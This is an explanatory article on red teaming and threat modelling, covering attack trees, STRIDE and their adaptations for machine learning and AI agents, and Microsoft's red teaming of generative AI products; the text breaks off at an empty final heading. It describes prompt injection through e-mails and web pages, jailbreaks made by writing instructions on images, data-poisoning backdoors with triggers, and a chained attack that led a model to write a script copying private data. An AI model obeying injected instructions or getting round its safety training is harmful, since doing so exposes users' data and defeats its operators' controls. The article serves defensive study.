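# Red teaming and threat modelling for advanced AI and autonomous weapons

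## Red teams, threat models and attack trees: how the methods work

Red teaming and threat modelling are methods for finding a system's weak points before an enemy does. A red team is a group with permission to act as an adversary against a system or a plan. A threat model is a statement of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what access and skill those attackers have, and what they want. Engineers often add an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the possible steps towards it as branches. Armies, banks and software companies used these methods for decades outside artificial intelligence. Researchers and defence ministries now apply them to chatbots, software agents and weapons that choose their own targets.

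### From war games to penetration tests

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed in Prussia early in the nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon began teaching the practice at a school at Fort Leavenworth, which trained officers to question the assumptions in a plan and argue the contrary case. Red teaming in this military sense does not have to involve computers. Williams CS (2023), a lecture at Williams College, keeps the broad meaning and defines red teaming as an independent capability to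 continuously challenge plans, operations and concepts.

Computers became a target for such teams once many users shared one machine and its owner had to rely on the operating system to keep their files apart. In the early 1970s the US Air Force was considering Multics, an operating system more secure than others of its day, for a data centre that would hold Secret and Top Secret material together. Two officers examined it between March 1972 and June 1973, and Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, reported the vulnerabilities. The abstract of the reprint, Karger and Schell (2002), in *Multics security evaluation*, mentions a penetration exercise on the system's existing computer and a preliminary one on the newer model. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, judged the individual flaws much less important than the demonstration that malicious software, such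 as a trap door (a hidden way in), could subvert the protection mechanism itself.

Groups like theirs were called tiger teams. The practice plainly dates from the 1970s, although Majumdar and colleagues place the name in the 1990s, when organisations hired specialists to attack their own defences. Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues broke into a large time-sharing system, partly for the educational value. Their paper, *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, treated penetration testing as something of a stopgap, recommending it as a cost-effective tool until better designs arrived. The design they had in mind was the "security kernel", a core of code small enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Penetration testing continued after that hope faded and became a trade.

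Penetration testers examine an application or network that a company gives them and list the flaws they find in the time allowed. A red team instead pursues a goal that a real opponent might have, such as copying the payroll database without the security staff noticing. The team needs only one working route and can ignore other flaws. Its members may phone an employee and pretend to be the help desk, or walk in through the loading bay, so they can succeed even when a penetration test has found no flaws. The exercise also tests how well the defenders, called the "blue team", detect and respond to the attack.

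Either kind of work needs rules of engagement, which are written limits on what the team may touch, when, and how. These rules also let people distinguish the testers from burglars. They might put the live payment system out of bounds, forbid visits to employees' homes, and give a number to call if something breaks.

Planners on both sides also use the military idea of a kill chain, the ordered steps an attacker must complete to achieve their goal. To steal data, an attacker might scout the target, send a deceptive e-mail, gain a foothold on one laptop, move across the network and copy files. The defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used, grouped by purpose. Red teams use it to imitate a particular group of attackers, and defenders use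 it to check which techniques they would notice.

### Threat modelling, step by step

Threat modelling can start earlier than any of this, while the system is still only a design. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at the bank JP Morgan Chase, traces the practice to the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. It says that threat modelling usually produces a description of the system, a list of threats and a list of countermeasures for each threat, and that this takes weeks to months by hand. The paper presents a tool to automate the work, so the team had a reason to stress how slow the manual process is.

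Analysts first need some idea of who might attack. *Performing threat modelling*, guidance from the British government's Government Security Group, treats this as a separate task called a threat assessment, which gathers information on the motivation, intent and capability of likely attackers. The assessment relies more on judgement than on measurement. In *Information security modeling*, a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, Kargén (2022) reproduces a textbook list of seven classes of adversary, with foreign intelligence services first and organised crime fourth. Kargén's own version moves organised crime up to second and has a question mark over whether malicious insiders should come first.

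For a web application in which employees file expense claims and managers approve them, for example, the analysts draw the parts (the employee's browser, the web server, the database and the link to payroll) and the data that flow between them. Then they mark the trust boundaries, where data cross from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. One boundary runs between the browser and the server, because an employee controls the browser and can make it send anything. Another separates the application from payroll.

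At each crossing they ask what could go wrong, using a checklist so that they don't consider only the attacks they already had in mind. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Crossman and colleagues credit to Kohnfelder and Garg (1999). Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, and Kargén pairs each with the property it violates.

| Threat | Property at stake | In the expenses application |
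|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An intruder logs in as a manager |
| Tampering | Integrity | An employee alters the amount after approval |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A manager denies having approved a claim |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One employee can read another's bank details |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests takes the site down at month's end |
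| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An employee bypasses the web page and calls the approval function directly |

The list is usually too long to act on, so the analysts rank it by risk. The textbook formula is R = P × C, where P is the probability that an adversary exploits a weakness and C is the cost to the victim. If an attack has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a defence that costs $30,000 a year would cost more than it saves. P is hard to estimate because, as Kargén notes, rare incidents leave few records and attackers change their minds. Many teams instead use a grid of words such as "unlikely" and "severe". The grid in Kargén's slides scores each combination from 1 to 5 and gives a rare catastrophe a 2, the same score as an unlikely "limited" loss. That may be acceptable for an expenses system, but anyone mainly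 worried about rare catastrophes has reason to question that score before using the grid.

The owner can respond to each high-ranked threat in four ways: make the attack harder (for example, by requiring a second approval for large claims), remove the feature that permits it, pass the risk to someone else through insurance or an outside login service, or accept the risk because preventing the attack would cost more than the damage. The analysts then check the result and repeat the process. A defence may fail to enforce the policy, or the policy itself may be wrong, in which case even a perfect defence protects the wrong thing. A penetration test or a red team is useful at this stage because its members were not in the meetings where everyone agreed on the assumptions.

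### Schneier's safe

STRIDE produces a flat list of threats, but real attacks combine steps. In a US patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) objected that the numerical methods of 1990s risk analysis forced every question into one rigid formula for annual loss, while the verbal methods were too loose to compare countermeasures. He proposed using a tree instead, and Schneier (1999) explained the idea to a wider public in *Attack Trees*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, with the example of a burglar and a safe.

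The root of the tree is "open the safe". Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed badly so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination branches into finding it written down and getting it from the owner, which in turn branches into threats, blackmail, bribery and eavesdropping. A node is an OR node if any one of its branches is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node, because the burglar has to both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

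The costs below come from Kargén's slides, which show the same tree with a price on each step. If the prices are in thousands of dollars, they match the totals in Schneier's text.

| Step | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Cut the safe open | $10,000 |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 |
| Install the safe improperly | $100,000 |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 |
| Bribe the owner | $20,000 |
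| Threaten the owner | $60,000 |
| Blackmail the owner | $100,000 |
| Listen to the owner's conversation | $20,000 |
| Get the owner to say the combination | $40,000 |

The costs of the leaves determine the costs of the nodes above them. An AND node costs the sum of its children, since the attacker must pay for all of them, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, since a sensible attacker will choose that one. In thousands of dollars, eavesdropping therefore costs 20 + 40 = 60. Getting the combination from the owner costs the minimum of 60, 100, 60 and 20, which is the bribe at 20. Learning the combination by any means costs the smaller of 75 and 20, again 20. The options at the root cost 30, 20, 10 and 100, so the cheapest attack is to cut the safe open for $10,000.

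Cutting the safe open takes special equipment, though, and for a burglar without it the cheapest attack is the $20,000 bribe. Schneier then supposes that the owner pays more to the person who knows the combination, which raises the price of a bribe to $80,000. The burglar switches to threats, which cost $60,000. The cost of the cheapest attack therefore rises by only $40,000, although the price of a bribe rose by $60,000. (Lock-picking must count as needing special equipment here, or the new minimum would be $30,000.) The defence does nothing against a burglar who owns a cutting torch, since the root of the full tree is still $10,000.

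That follows from the minimum rule, because spending on any branch other than the cheapest leaves the root's value unchanged, and spending on the cheapest raises it only until another branch becomes the cheapest. Suppose thicker steel raises the price of cutting to $50,000. The root then rises from $10,000 to $20,000, the price of the bribe. With the higher salary as well, it rises to $30,000, the price of picking the lock. Schneier made the same point about PGP, an e-mail encryption program whose users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. An attacker who can plant software to record keystrokes doesn't need to break a key of either length.

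Nodes can carry labels other than cost, and the rule for combining labels depends on what they describe. *Intro to Threat Modeling* (2025), from a computer-security course at the University of North Carolina, uses the example of whether the victim will detect the attack. An AND node is detectable if any of its steps is, but an OR node is detectable only if every alternative is, because the attacker will choose an undetectable one if it exists. The rules are reversed for whether the attacker can work remotely, since an AND node requires every step to be remote and an OR node requires only one remote option.

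Later work made the diagrams more exact. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a pickpocket who succeeds by skill or by luck. Both routes include walking next to the victim, so two branches share one step and the diagram is no longer strictly a tree. If both children of an AND node depend on the same step, adding up their costs would count that step twice. The lucky route also requires the pickpocket to be beside the victim before a traffic accident distracts everyone, and a special gate, the sequential AND, represents this order.

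None of this helps with an attack that nobody thought of. Schneier advises handing the tree to someone else to add branches, over several months if necessary, and concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten one. The drawbacks UNC lists include that a tree is never complete and that it gives a false sense of accuracy. The false sense of accuracy seems to me worse in practice, but it is at least visible in the safe example, where the result depends on an invented figure, the $60,000 for threats. Attack trees are still in use despite these faults. The toolbox for managing cyber risk published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a section on them, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

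### Why a learned model is a different target

Somebody wrote the rule in the expenses application that says who may approve a claim, so if the rule is wrong, an engineer can correct the faulty line of code. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes instead from a training procedure that adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. When the model fails, there is usually no single line to correct, and retraining to remove one fault can disturb behaviour elsewhere. Machine-learning models also have some openings for attackers that the safe and the expenses application do not.

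An evasion attack alters an input or an object so that a trained model gives the wrong output for it. A simple classifier shows why small alterations can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each pixel of a picture by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "vehicle" if the total is above zero. An attacker who shifts every pixel by the same small amount, each in the direction that lowers the total, reduces the total by that amount times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 10,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total falls by 2. A picture that scored 1.5 now scores -0.5 and is no longer labelled "vehicle". Modern networks are more complicated, but small changes can accumulate in them in a similar way.

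Data poisoning takes place earlier. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model fails as intended, perhaps only when a particular mark appears in the image. The closest precedent is the trap door that worried Karger and Schell. In both cases the attacker acts before the system enters service, and testers who see it behave normally may never find the trigger.

Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, so a trust boundary drawn between them on a diagram does not correspond to any reliable separation inside the model.

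The difficulty of these attacks depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals fully, and in the toy case could read each weight to see which way to push each pixel. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs and has to find the right direction through repeated queries. Penetration testers make a similar distinction between tests with and without the source code. A model that withstands a week of black-box attack may still fall quickly to someone with a copy of its weights, so a test report that leaves out the level of access is close to useless.

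### Autonomous weapons and two kinds of test

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator, a definition close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. If such a weapon uses a learned model to recognise targets, it has the weaknesses of learned models, and its threat model starts from an unusually capable adversary. An opposing army has money and engineers, controls part of the scene that the weapon's sensors observe, and may capture one of the weapons and take it apart, which would bring its access closer to white-box than black-box.

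Armed forces test weapons in two settings. Developmental testing checks whether a weapon still being built meets its specification, for instance whether its sensor picks out a truck at the required distance. In operational testing, the kind of troops who would use the weapon try it under realistic conditions before it is fielded. Searching for individual flaws suits development, when they are cheap to fix. A red team that plays a thinking enemy is most useful in operational testing, where it has a whole unit to outwit, but it finds problems late, when they cost more to fix.

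### The 2018 proposal

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early and prominent report suggesting that AI developers adopt these methods. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. They considered AI both as a tool for attackers and as a target, and named adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion attacks) and data poisoning as ways to exploit it. One of their four main recommendations was to identify good practice in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt it where it applied to AI. Red teaming came first in the list of practices to "explore and potentially implement", ahead of formal verification and the responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities.

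The word "explore" was apt because the proposal did not specify who would do the work. Penetration testers are trained in networks, software and the habits of the people who run them, but not in how a training set shapes a model. Machine-learning researchers, for their part, have seldom had to think like attackers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this gap when they recommended bringing a wider range of experts into the discussion, but they did not fill it.

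The threat model was also unsettled. The report dealt only with people or organisations that use AI, or compromise an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It excluded unintended harm and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. Its adversary is therefore always a human acting deliberately. The report left it to others to decide whether a red team should also look for failures that need no attacker, or treat the AI system itself as the adversary.

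Majumdar and colleagues' account suggests that few people took up the proposal at once. They write that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI knew about red teaming except people who had come from the military or cybersecurity, though this is an impression unsupported by a survey.

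## STRIDE and attack trees rewritten for machine learning

In November 2019 Microsoft, where STRIDE originated, published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a machine-learning supplement to its threat-modelling guidance. It kept the usual diagrams and questions but moved the trust boundary. In the expenses application, the company's own database sits on the trusted side, but Marshall and colleagues told analysts to assume that an attacker had already compromised both the training data and its supplier. Their questions for a design review include "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?"

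They also listed eleven threats to machine learning systems and gave each a "traditional parallel", so that a security engineer who had never trained a model could judge how serious it was. Targeted data poisoning resembles an intruder keeping a permanent foothold on a computer. Shining coloured light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it counts as elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls what the car does. Some parallels fit badly. The entry for copying a model by querying it gives the parallel as "read-only tampering", which is close to a contradiction, and ends with a question mark.

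Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, found much of this familiar. On his blog, Shostack + Friends, he pointed out that "are you training from user-supplied inputs?" amounts to asking whether the analyst's diagram includes the training data. This is a fair criticism of the supplement's novelty, but it also suggests that the old method works on learned systems if the diagram starts early enough to include that data. Marshall and colleagues warned against neglecting ordinary security, because attackers still found it easier to break the software underneath a model than to attack the learning. Microsoft still refers developers of generative AI to the 2019 document.

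A more systematic adaptation, STRIDE-AI, appeared at a conference in 2021, and *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes it in detail. The method begins with failure mode and effects analysis, which originated in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. The analyst lists the inputs and outputs of a model's development, such as labelled data, software libraries and the trained model, and asks how each could fail at its job. Like STPA, a newer method of hazard analysis, this stage does not assume an attacker. The analyst then matches each failure to one of six security properties, each of which corresponds to a STRIDE threat.

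Mauri and Damiani had to redefine the security properties for learned systems. They call a training set confidential if observing the trained model reveals no more about any one entry than observing a model trained with a random entry in its place. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by finding the most similar training example, fails this test because it stores the training examples.

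Their test case was a system that predicts equipment failures at solar plants. Data loggers at each plant sign their readings, and the operator's platform adds labels afterwards. The attack tree for tampering with the training data has one branch for injecting false readings and another for flipping the labels on genuine ones. The signatures let the analyst delete the branch for false readings, but they don't protect the labels. An analyst who had marked the whole data stream as signed would have missed that. Mauri and Damiani ranked the threats with DREAD, which scores them on damage, ease of attack and similar qualities, though they concede that its ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent.

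### Tools that suggest the threats

An analyst using Mauri and Damiani's method matches failures to threats by hand. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates some of this work. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, then draws the system using 72 symbols for AI components. The software identifies the components in the drawing and looks up known threats and countermeasures in published catalogues. The user then discards irrelevant threats, chooses defences and estimates the cost of the remaining risk.

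A law firm tried the tool on a plan to have a language model draft objection letters. The firm's stated goal was to keep customer data confidential. The tool found ten assets in the drawing, four of them relevant to that goal, and suggested six threats to the customer data. After the architect excluded threats to model training, three remained: leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database. The firm already ran that database in the cloud, so it concentrated on the prompt and the output.

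The financial estimates are less convincing. The firm guessed that leaks might cause it to lose customers between zero and five times in ten years, costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. After 100,000 simulated draws, the tool calculated a "pessimistic" loss, at the 80th percentile, of about 2.67 million francs, although five incidents at the highest estimate would cost only 2.5 million. Von der Assen and colleagues say that nobody can prove such estimates correct because data on AI risks are lacking, but this result is hard to reconcile even with the firm's own estimates.

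*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, December 2025) automates reading the diagram for AI agents. It uses three image-reading models trained to spot threats in a diagram, and a language model to merge their answers. It also adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, corrupted memory and unsafe use of tools. The new category reminds analysts to think about agents, but it overlaps with the others. For example, if a hidden instruction makes an agent send out a customer's file, the attack belongs under both A and information disclosure.

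The evidence for ASTRIDE is weak. The dataset contained about 1,200 synthetic diagrams, of which roughly 200 were kept for testing. The paper shows that one model flagged a single threat in a sample diagram before training and three afterwards, and it acknowledges signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its examples. It gives no accuracy score for the test diagrams to support its conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

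### The STRIDE-AI of 2026

In May 2026, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presented an unrelated method under the same name as Mauri and Damiani's, without citing them. The older method works through assets and their failures, while the 2026 method translates each STRIDE category directly into an AI failure.

| STRIDE category | Failure in the 2026 method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to GPT-4 and records the code that users paste in |
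| Tampering | Poisoning of the data or model | Planted training examples make the model misclassify anything that carries a trigger |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | With logging switched off, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially built inputs drive up energy use and delay |
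| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training |

The table has no row for evasion attacks, although Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend a software toolbox for testing against them. The analogy in the last row is also loose. An intruder who gains administrator rights can open files that were previously off limits, but a chatbot that stops following its safety training gains no new access.

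The method has four steps. The analyst draws the data flow from collection to the model's answer and marks the "probabilistic trust boundaries", goes through the table at each boundary, builds attack trees for the threats found there, and chooses defences by risk score. The paper includes a sample tree for an application built on a language model.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried this on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. In an attack tree, the attack that worried them most is an AND node, because a hostile e-mail has to reach the chatbot's context and the model has to treat its contents as instructions. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each three times. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 80% to about 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around the e-mails.

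Those percentages are probably rounded, since one category has a success rate of 85%, and 85% of 30 runs is not a whole number. The definition of success was also broad enough to include any answer outside the chatbot's intended scope, so a chatbot that claimed to have granted someone administrator rights would count even if nobody's rights had changed.

The same figures can illustrate a probabilistic trust boundary, which Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz leave undefined. In the expenses application, the server checks whether the caller is a manager, and if the code is correct it refuses every caller who isn't. When a model has to decide whether a sentence in an e-mail is information or an order, the boundary holds only some of the time. If each attempt has a 0.15 probability of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, the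 same as the success rate of a single attempt before the repair. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but such a boundary clearly needs a limit on retries and an ordinary permission check behind it.

Risk is scored as R = L × I, with likelihood and impact each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low. Likelihood depends on the skill and equipment an attack takes, from 1 for attacks that need large resources and have no public tools to 5 for attacks that almost anyone can run. The chatbot scored 4 × 5 = 20 before the repair and 2 × 5 = 10 after it. The repair changed how often the attack worked but did not obviously change the skill or tools an attacker needed, so the drop in likelihood from 4 to 2 doesn't follow from the definition.

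A worse problem is that multiplying likelihood by impact underrates rare catastrophes. An attack rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact scores 5, which is "low", even if the impact is a complete failure of the safety controls. Kargén's grid treated rare catastrophes in much the same way. In newer guidance, Microsoft rejects the multiplication for systems used on a massive scale, because a fault that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. Microsoft recommends setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. That seems the better rule for a widely used chatbot, although a company with many severe threats will still have to decide which to tackle first.

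### An attack tree for an inspection robot

Attack trees can include probabilities as well as costs. Consider a robot that patrols a chemical plant and photographs the pipes, with a classifier that labels each picture "sound" or "damaged". The attacker wants the classifier to label a damaged pipe "sound". One way is to corrupt the training data, which requires gaining access to the data and adding poisoned pictures that survive data cleaning. The other is to place a misleading object, such as a patterned sticker, beside the damage. The three starting probabilities below are invented.

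| Node | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gain access to the training data | Estimate | 0.1 |
| Poisoned pictures survive cleaning | Estimate | 0.5 |
| Corrupt the training data (AND) | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Misleading object works | Estimate | 0.2 |
| Robot passes the damaged pipe (OR) | 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 | 0.24 |

An AND node multiplies the probabilities of its steps, which is correct here if 0.5 is the chance of surviving the cleaning once the attacker has access. The OR node's probability is 1 minus the chance that both routes fail, or 1 − (0.95 × 0.8) = 0.24. Adding 0.05 and 0.2 would give 0.25, which double-counts the 1% of cases in which both routes succeed. The 0.24 assumes that the attacker tries both routes. An attacker who had to choose one would use the sticker and succeed with a probability of 0.2.

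The figure of 0.24 holds only if the routes are independent, and they may not be. An insider could be well placed for both, or could poison the data so that the classifier responds to one particular sticker. Dependence matters little with these numbers, because the total must lie between 0.2 and 0.25 however the routes are linked. A missing route could matter more, and this tree has no branch for changing the robot's weights after training. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe how attackers could combine weaknesses in a model, its software and its hardware, for instance by using a malicious prompt to trigger a software bug that alters the model's weights in memory.

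Testers can measure some of the leaves. They could put stickers on real pipes and count the failures, or plant bad pictures in a copy of the training data and count how many the cleaning removes. But small trials leave a lot of doubt. If the sticker works in 4 trials out of 20, the estimate is 0.2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. Across that range, the total varies from 0.11 to 0.47. The trial also measures only the testers' sticker, and a better-equipped attacker might make a better one. The 0.1 for access is harder to measure because it depends on staff, contractors and suppliers over a period the analyst has to specify. It will usually be an expert's guess, as are many inputs to numerical models of harm from frontier AI.

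In *Graph of Effort*, Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025) tried to reduce this guesswork with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ready-made tool exists. Their method concerns attackers who use AI, and they say it still needs empirical validation.

An attack tree can still guide spending when the probabilities at its leaves are uncertain. Halving the chance that poisoned pictures survive cleaning reduces the total from 0.24 to 0.22. Halving the chance that the sticker works, perhaps by photographing each pipe from two angles, reduces it to 0.145. With the other values fixed, better cleaning would be the more effective measure only if the probability of access exceeded 0.4, four times the estimate, so the plant's owner can rely on this comparison more than on the 0.24.

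### MITRE ATLAS

A catalogue of known attacks can supply some of the branches that an analyst forgets. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a companion to ATT&CK for AI, groups techniques by the attacker's purpose and calls each purpose a "tactic". CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes two tactics with no counterpart in ATT&CK. "AI Model Access" covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from using a public query service to possessing the weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model offline to develop an evasion attack.

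The May 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders. EC-Council, a certification body for security staff, also counts 57 case studies and 35 countermeasures. In September 2025, ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The growth is a poor measure of how fast attacks are spreading, because it partly reflects more contributors. One of them, the security company Zenity, helped add techniques for attacking agents.

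The catalogue mixes real incidents with demonstrations by researchers and red teams. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique with the strength of the evidence for it, starting at "feasible" for those shown to work in a research setting. Cunningham (2026) mentions a filter for sorting techniques by this label. An analyst still has to work out which entries apply to a given system and how likely they are.

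ATLAS includes an incident involving Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations as they took place. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users sent Tay abusive messages, it retrained on them, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself. Access to the training data was the hard step in the robot's tree, with a probability of 0.1, but Tay's design gave that access to anyone with a Twitter account.

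### Evidence from users

Evidence that these methods help practitioners is thin. Of the STRIDE adaptations and tools described above, only ThreatFinderAI has a user study, with seven participants. Von der Assen and colleagues first asked four experts to model the threats to a healthcare data platform. The experts searched reports and papers manually and identified 44 threats. Seven people without security training then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of them (two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist) had found all the relevant threats. The participants' ratings of the tool on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100, with an average of about 62.

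The pharmacist's success is encouraging, but the task was easier than the experts' had been. The tool's library of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list, so participants were selecting from a list that already contained the right answers. Nobody attempted the task without the tool for comparison. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats participants kept, which matters because anyone who accepted every suggestion would have missed none of the experts' threats.

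Larger studies have examined what practitioners know rather than whether a method helps them. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. They also cite a study of 72 practitioners that found low awareness of the threats. In their own survey of 12 professionals, people with a security education were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017), while a background in machine learning had no significant link to worry. With 12 people and six such comparisons, that result is only suggestive. They also ran a hacking contest in which students poisoned a chatbot's training data, and found that it interested the students.

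These findings show that help is needed, but not that a modified STRIDE provides it. A more useful trial would give two groups the same system design and teach only one group the AI-specific method. A red team would then attack the finished system, and the researchers would check which group had listed the attacks that worked.

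## Red teaming of generative AI products at Microsoft and at DEF CON

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, the year before it published its machine-learning supplement to STRIDE. The team started with ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on classifiers, and turned to chatbots and "copilots" (assistants built into other software) after ChatGPT appeared. Between 2021 and October 2024 it ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, a group called AI Village opened similar work to the public in 2023 and 2024. Both Microsoft's team and the DEF CON hackers had trouble saying when a model's answer counts as a failure.

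### One form for every attack

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe every finding under the same headings. The actor is the person whom the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary customer. Techniques carry their names from ATT&CK or ATLAS where the catalogues have one. Two of the paper's five case studies look like this:

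| Heading | Video-processing application | Chatbot with a user in distress |
|---|---|---|
| System | A service that processes video with generative AI | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | Adversarial user | Distressed user |
| Techniques | Scan the service, exploit a public-facing application, escalate privileges | Role-play, listed under the tactic "Defense Evasion" |
| Procedure | Upload a malicious video file and watch the replies for details of internal resources | Hold long conversations in which the user expresses depressive thoughts or an intent to self-harm |
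| Weakness | Server-side request forgery | Improper safety training |
| Impact | Unauthorised privileges | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

In a server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server inside a company's network to send requests to machines that the attacker can't contact directly. The cause here was an out-of-date copy of FFmpeg, a program for handling video. The product's engineers updated it and moved it to an environment isolated from the network. The flaw had nothing to do with machine learning, and a tester could check the repair by uploading the same file again.

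The chatbot fits the form less well. "Defense Evasion" describes intruders getting round a system's protections, but a person in distress isn't trying to get round anything. "Improper safety training" means little more than that the chatbot might answer badly. The word "possible" in the last row also matters, because the testers had no settled way yet to tell a harmful reply from a clumsy one. Bullwinkel and colleagues were still writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, with examples of acceptable and risky behaviour.

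Another case study also involved no malicious user, but its results could be counted. The team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. The paper shows four of the pictures but gives no totals. Suppose 45 of 50 bosses were men. The 95% confidence interval for the generator's true rate would run from about 79% to 96%, so it would clearly depict most bosses as men. Microsoft would still have to decide whether to compare that rate with 50% or with the share of men among real bosses.

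### What security experience supplied

Some of the paper's eight lessons would have been familiar to a penetration tester in the 1990s. One is that attackers use the simplest method that works. Much academic research on evasion attacks relies on gradients, which are calculated through the model's weights and show which small change to an input will change the output most. Gradient-based attacks need nearly full access to the model's internals and a lot of computing. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and others of 100 phishing pages that may have been built to fool a machine-learning detector, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or stretched company logos. The Microsoft team found that a simple method also worked on a model that reads both text and images. The model usually refused a typed request for illegal content, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions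 on a picture.

Another inherited lesson is to attack the whole system. In one operation, the team used prompts to discover a product's internal functions, planted instructions that got the model to write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to copy private data. In an attack tree, these three steps would be children of an AND node. A test of the model alone would have missed the third step.

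Ordinary security flaws still mattered a great deal. The abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk on the team's work, gives traditional security failures, such as credentials left in a copilot's source code, "top billing" over prompt injection. This agrees with the warning in Microsoft's 2019 guidance. But neither the abstract nor the paper reports how many operations found each kind of flaw, so the ranking is an insider's impression.

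The team also draws its view of defence from security economics. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Safety training can therefore make jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore that training) harder, but not impossible. As with Schneier's safe, the defender tries to make even the easiest attack take more effort than it is worth. The team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

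### Where it ran out

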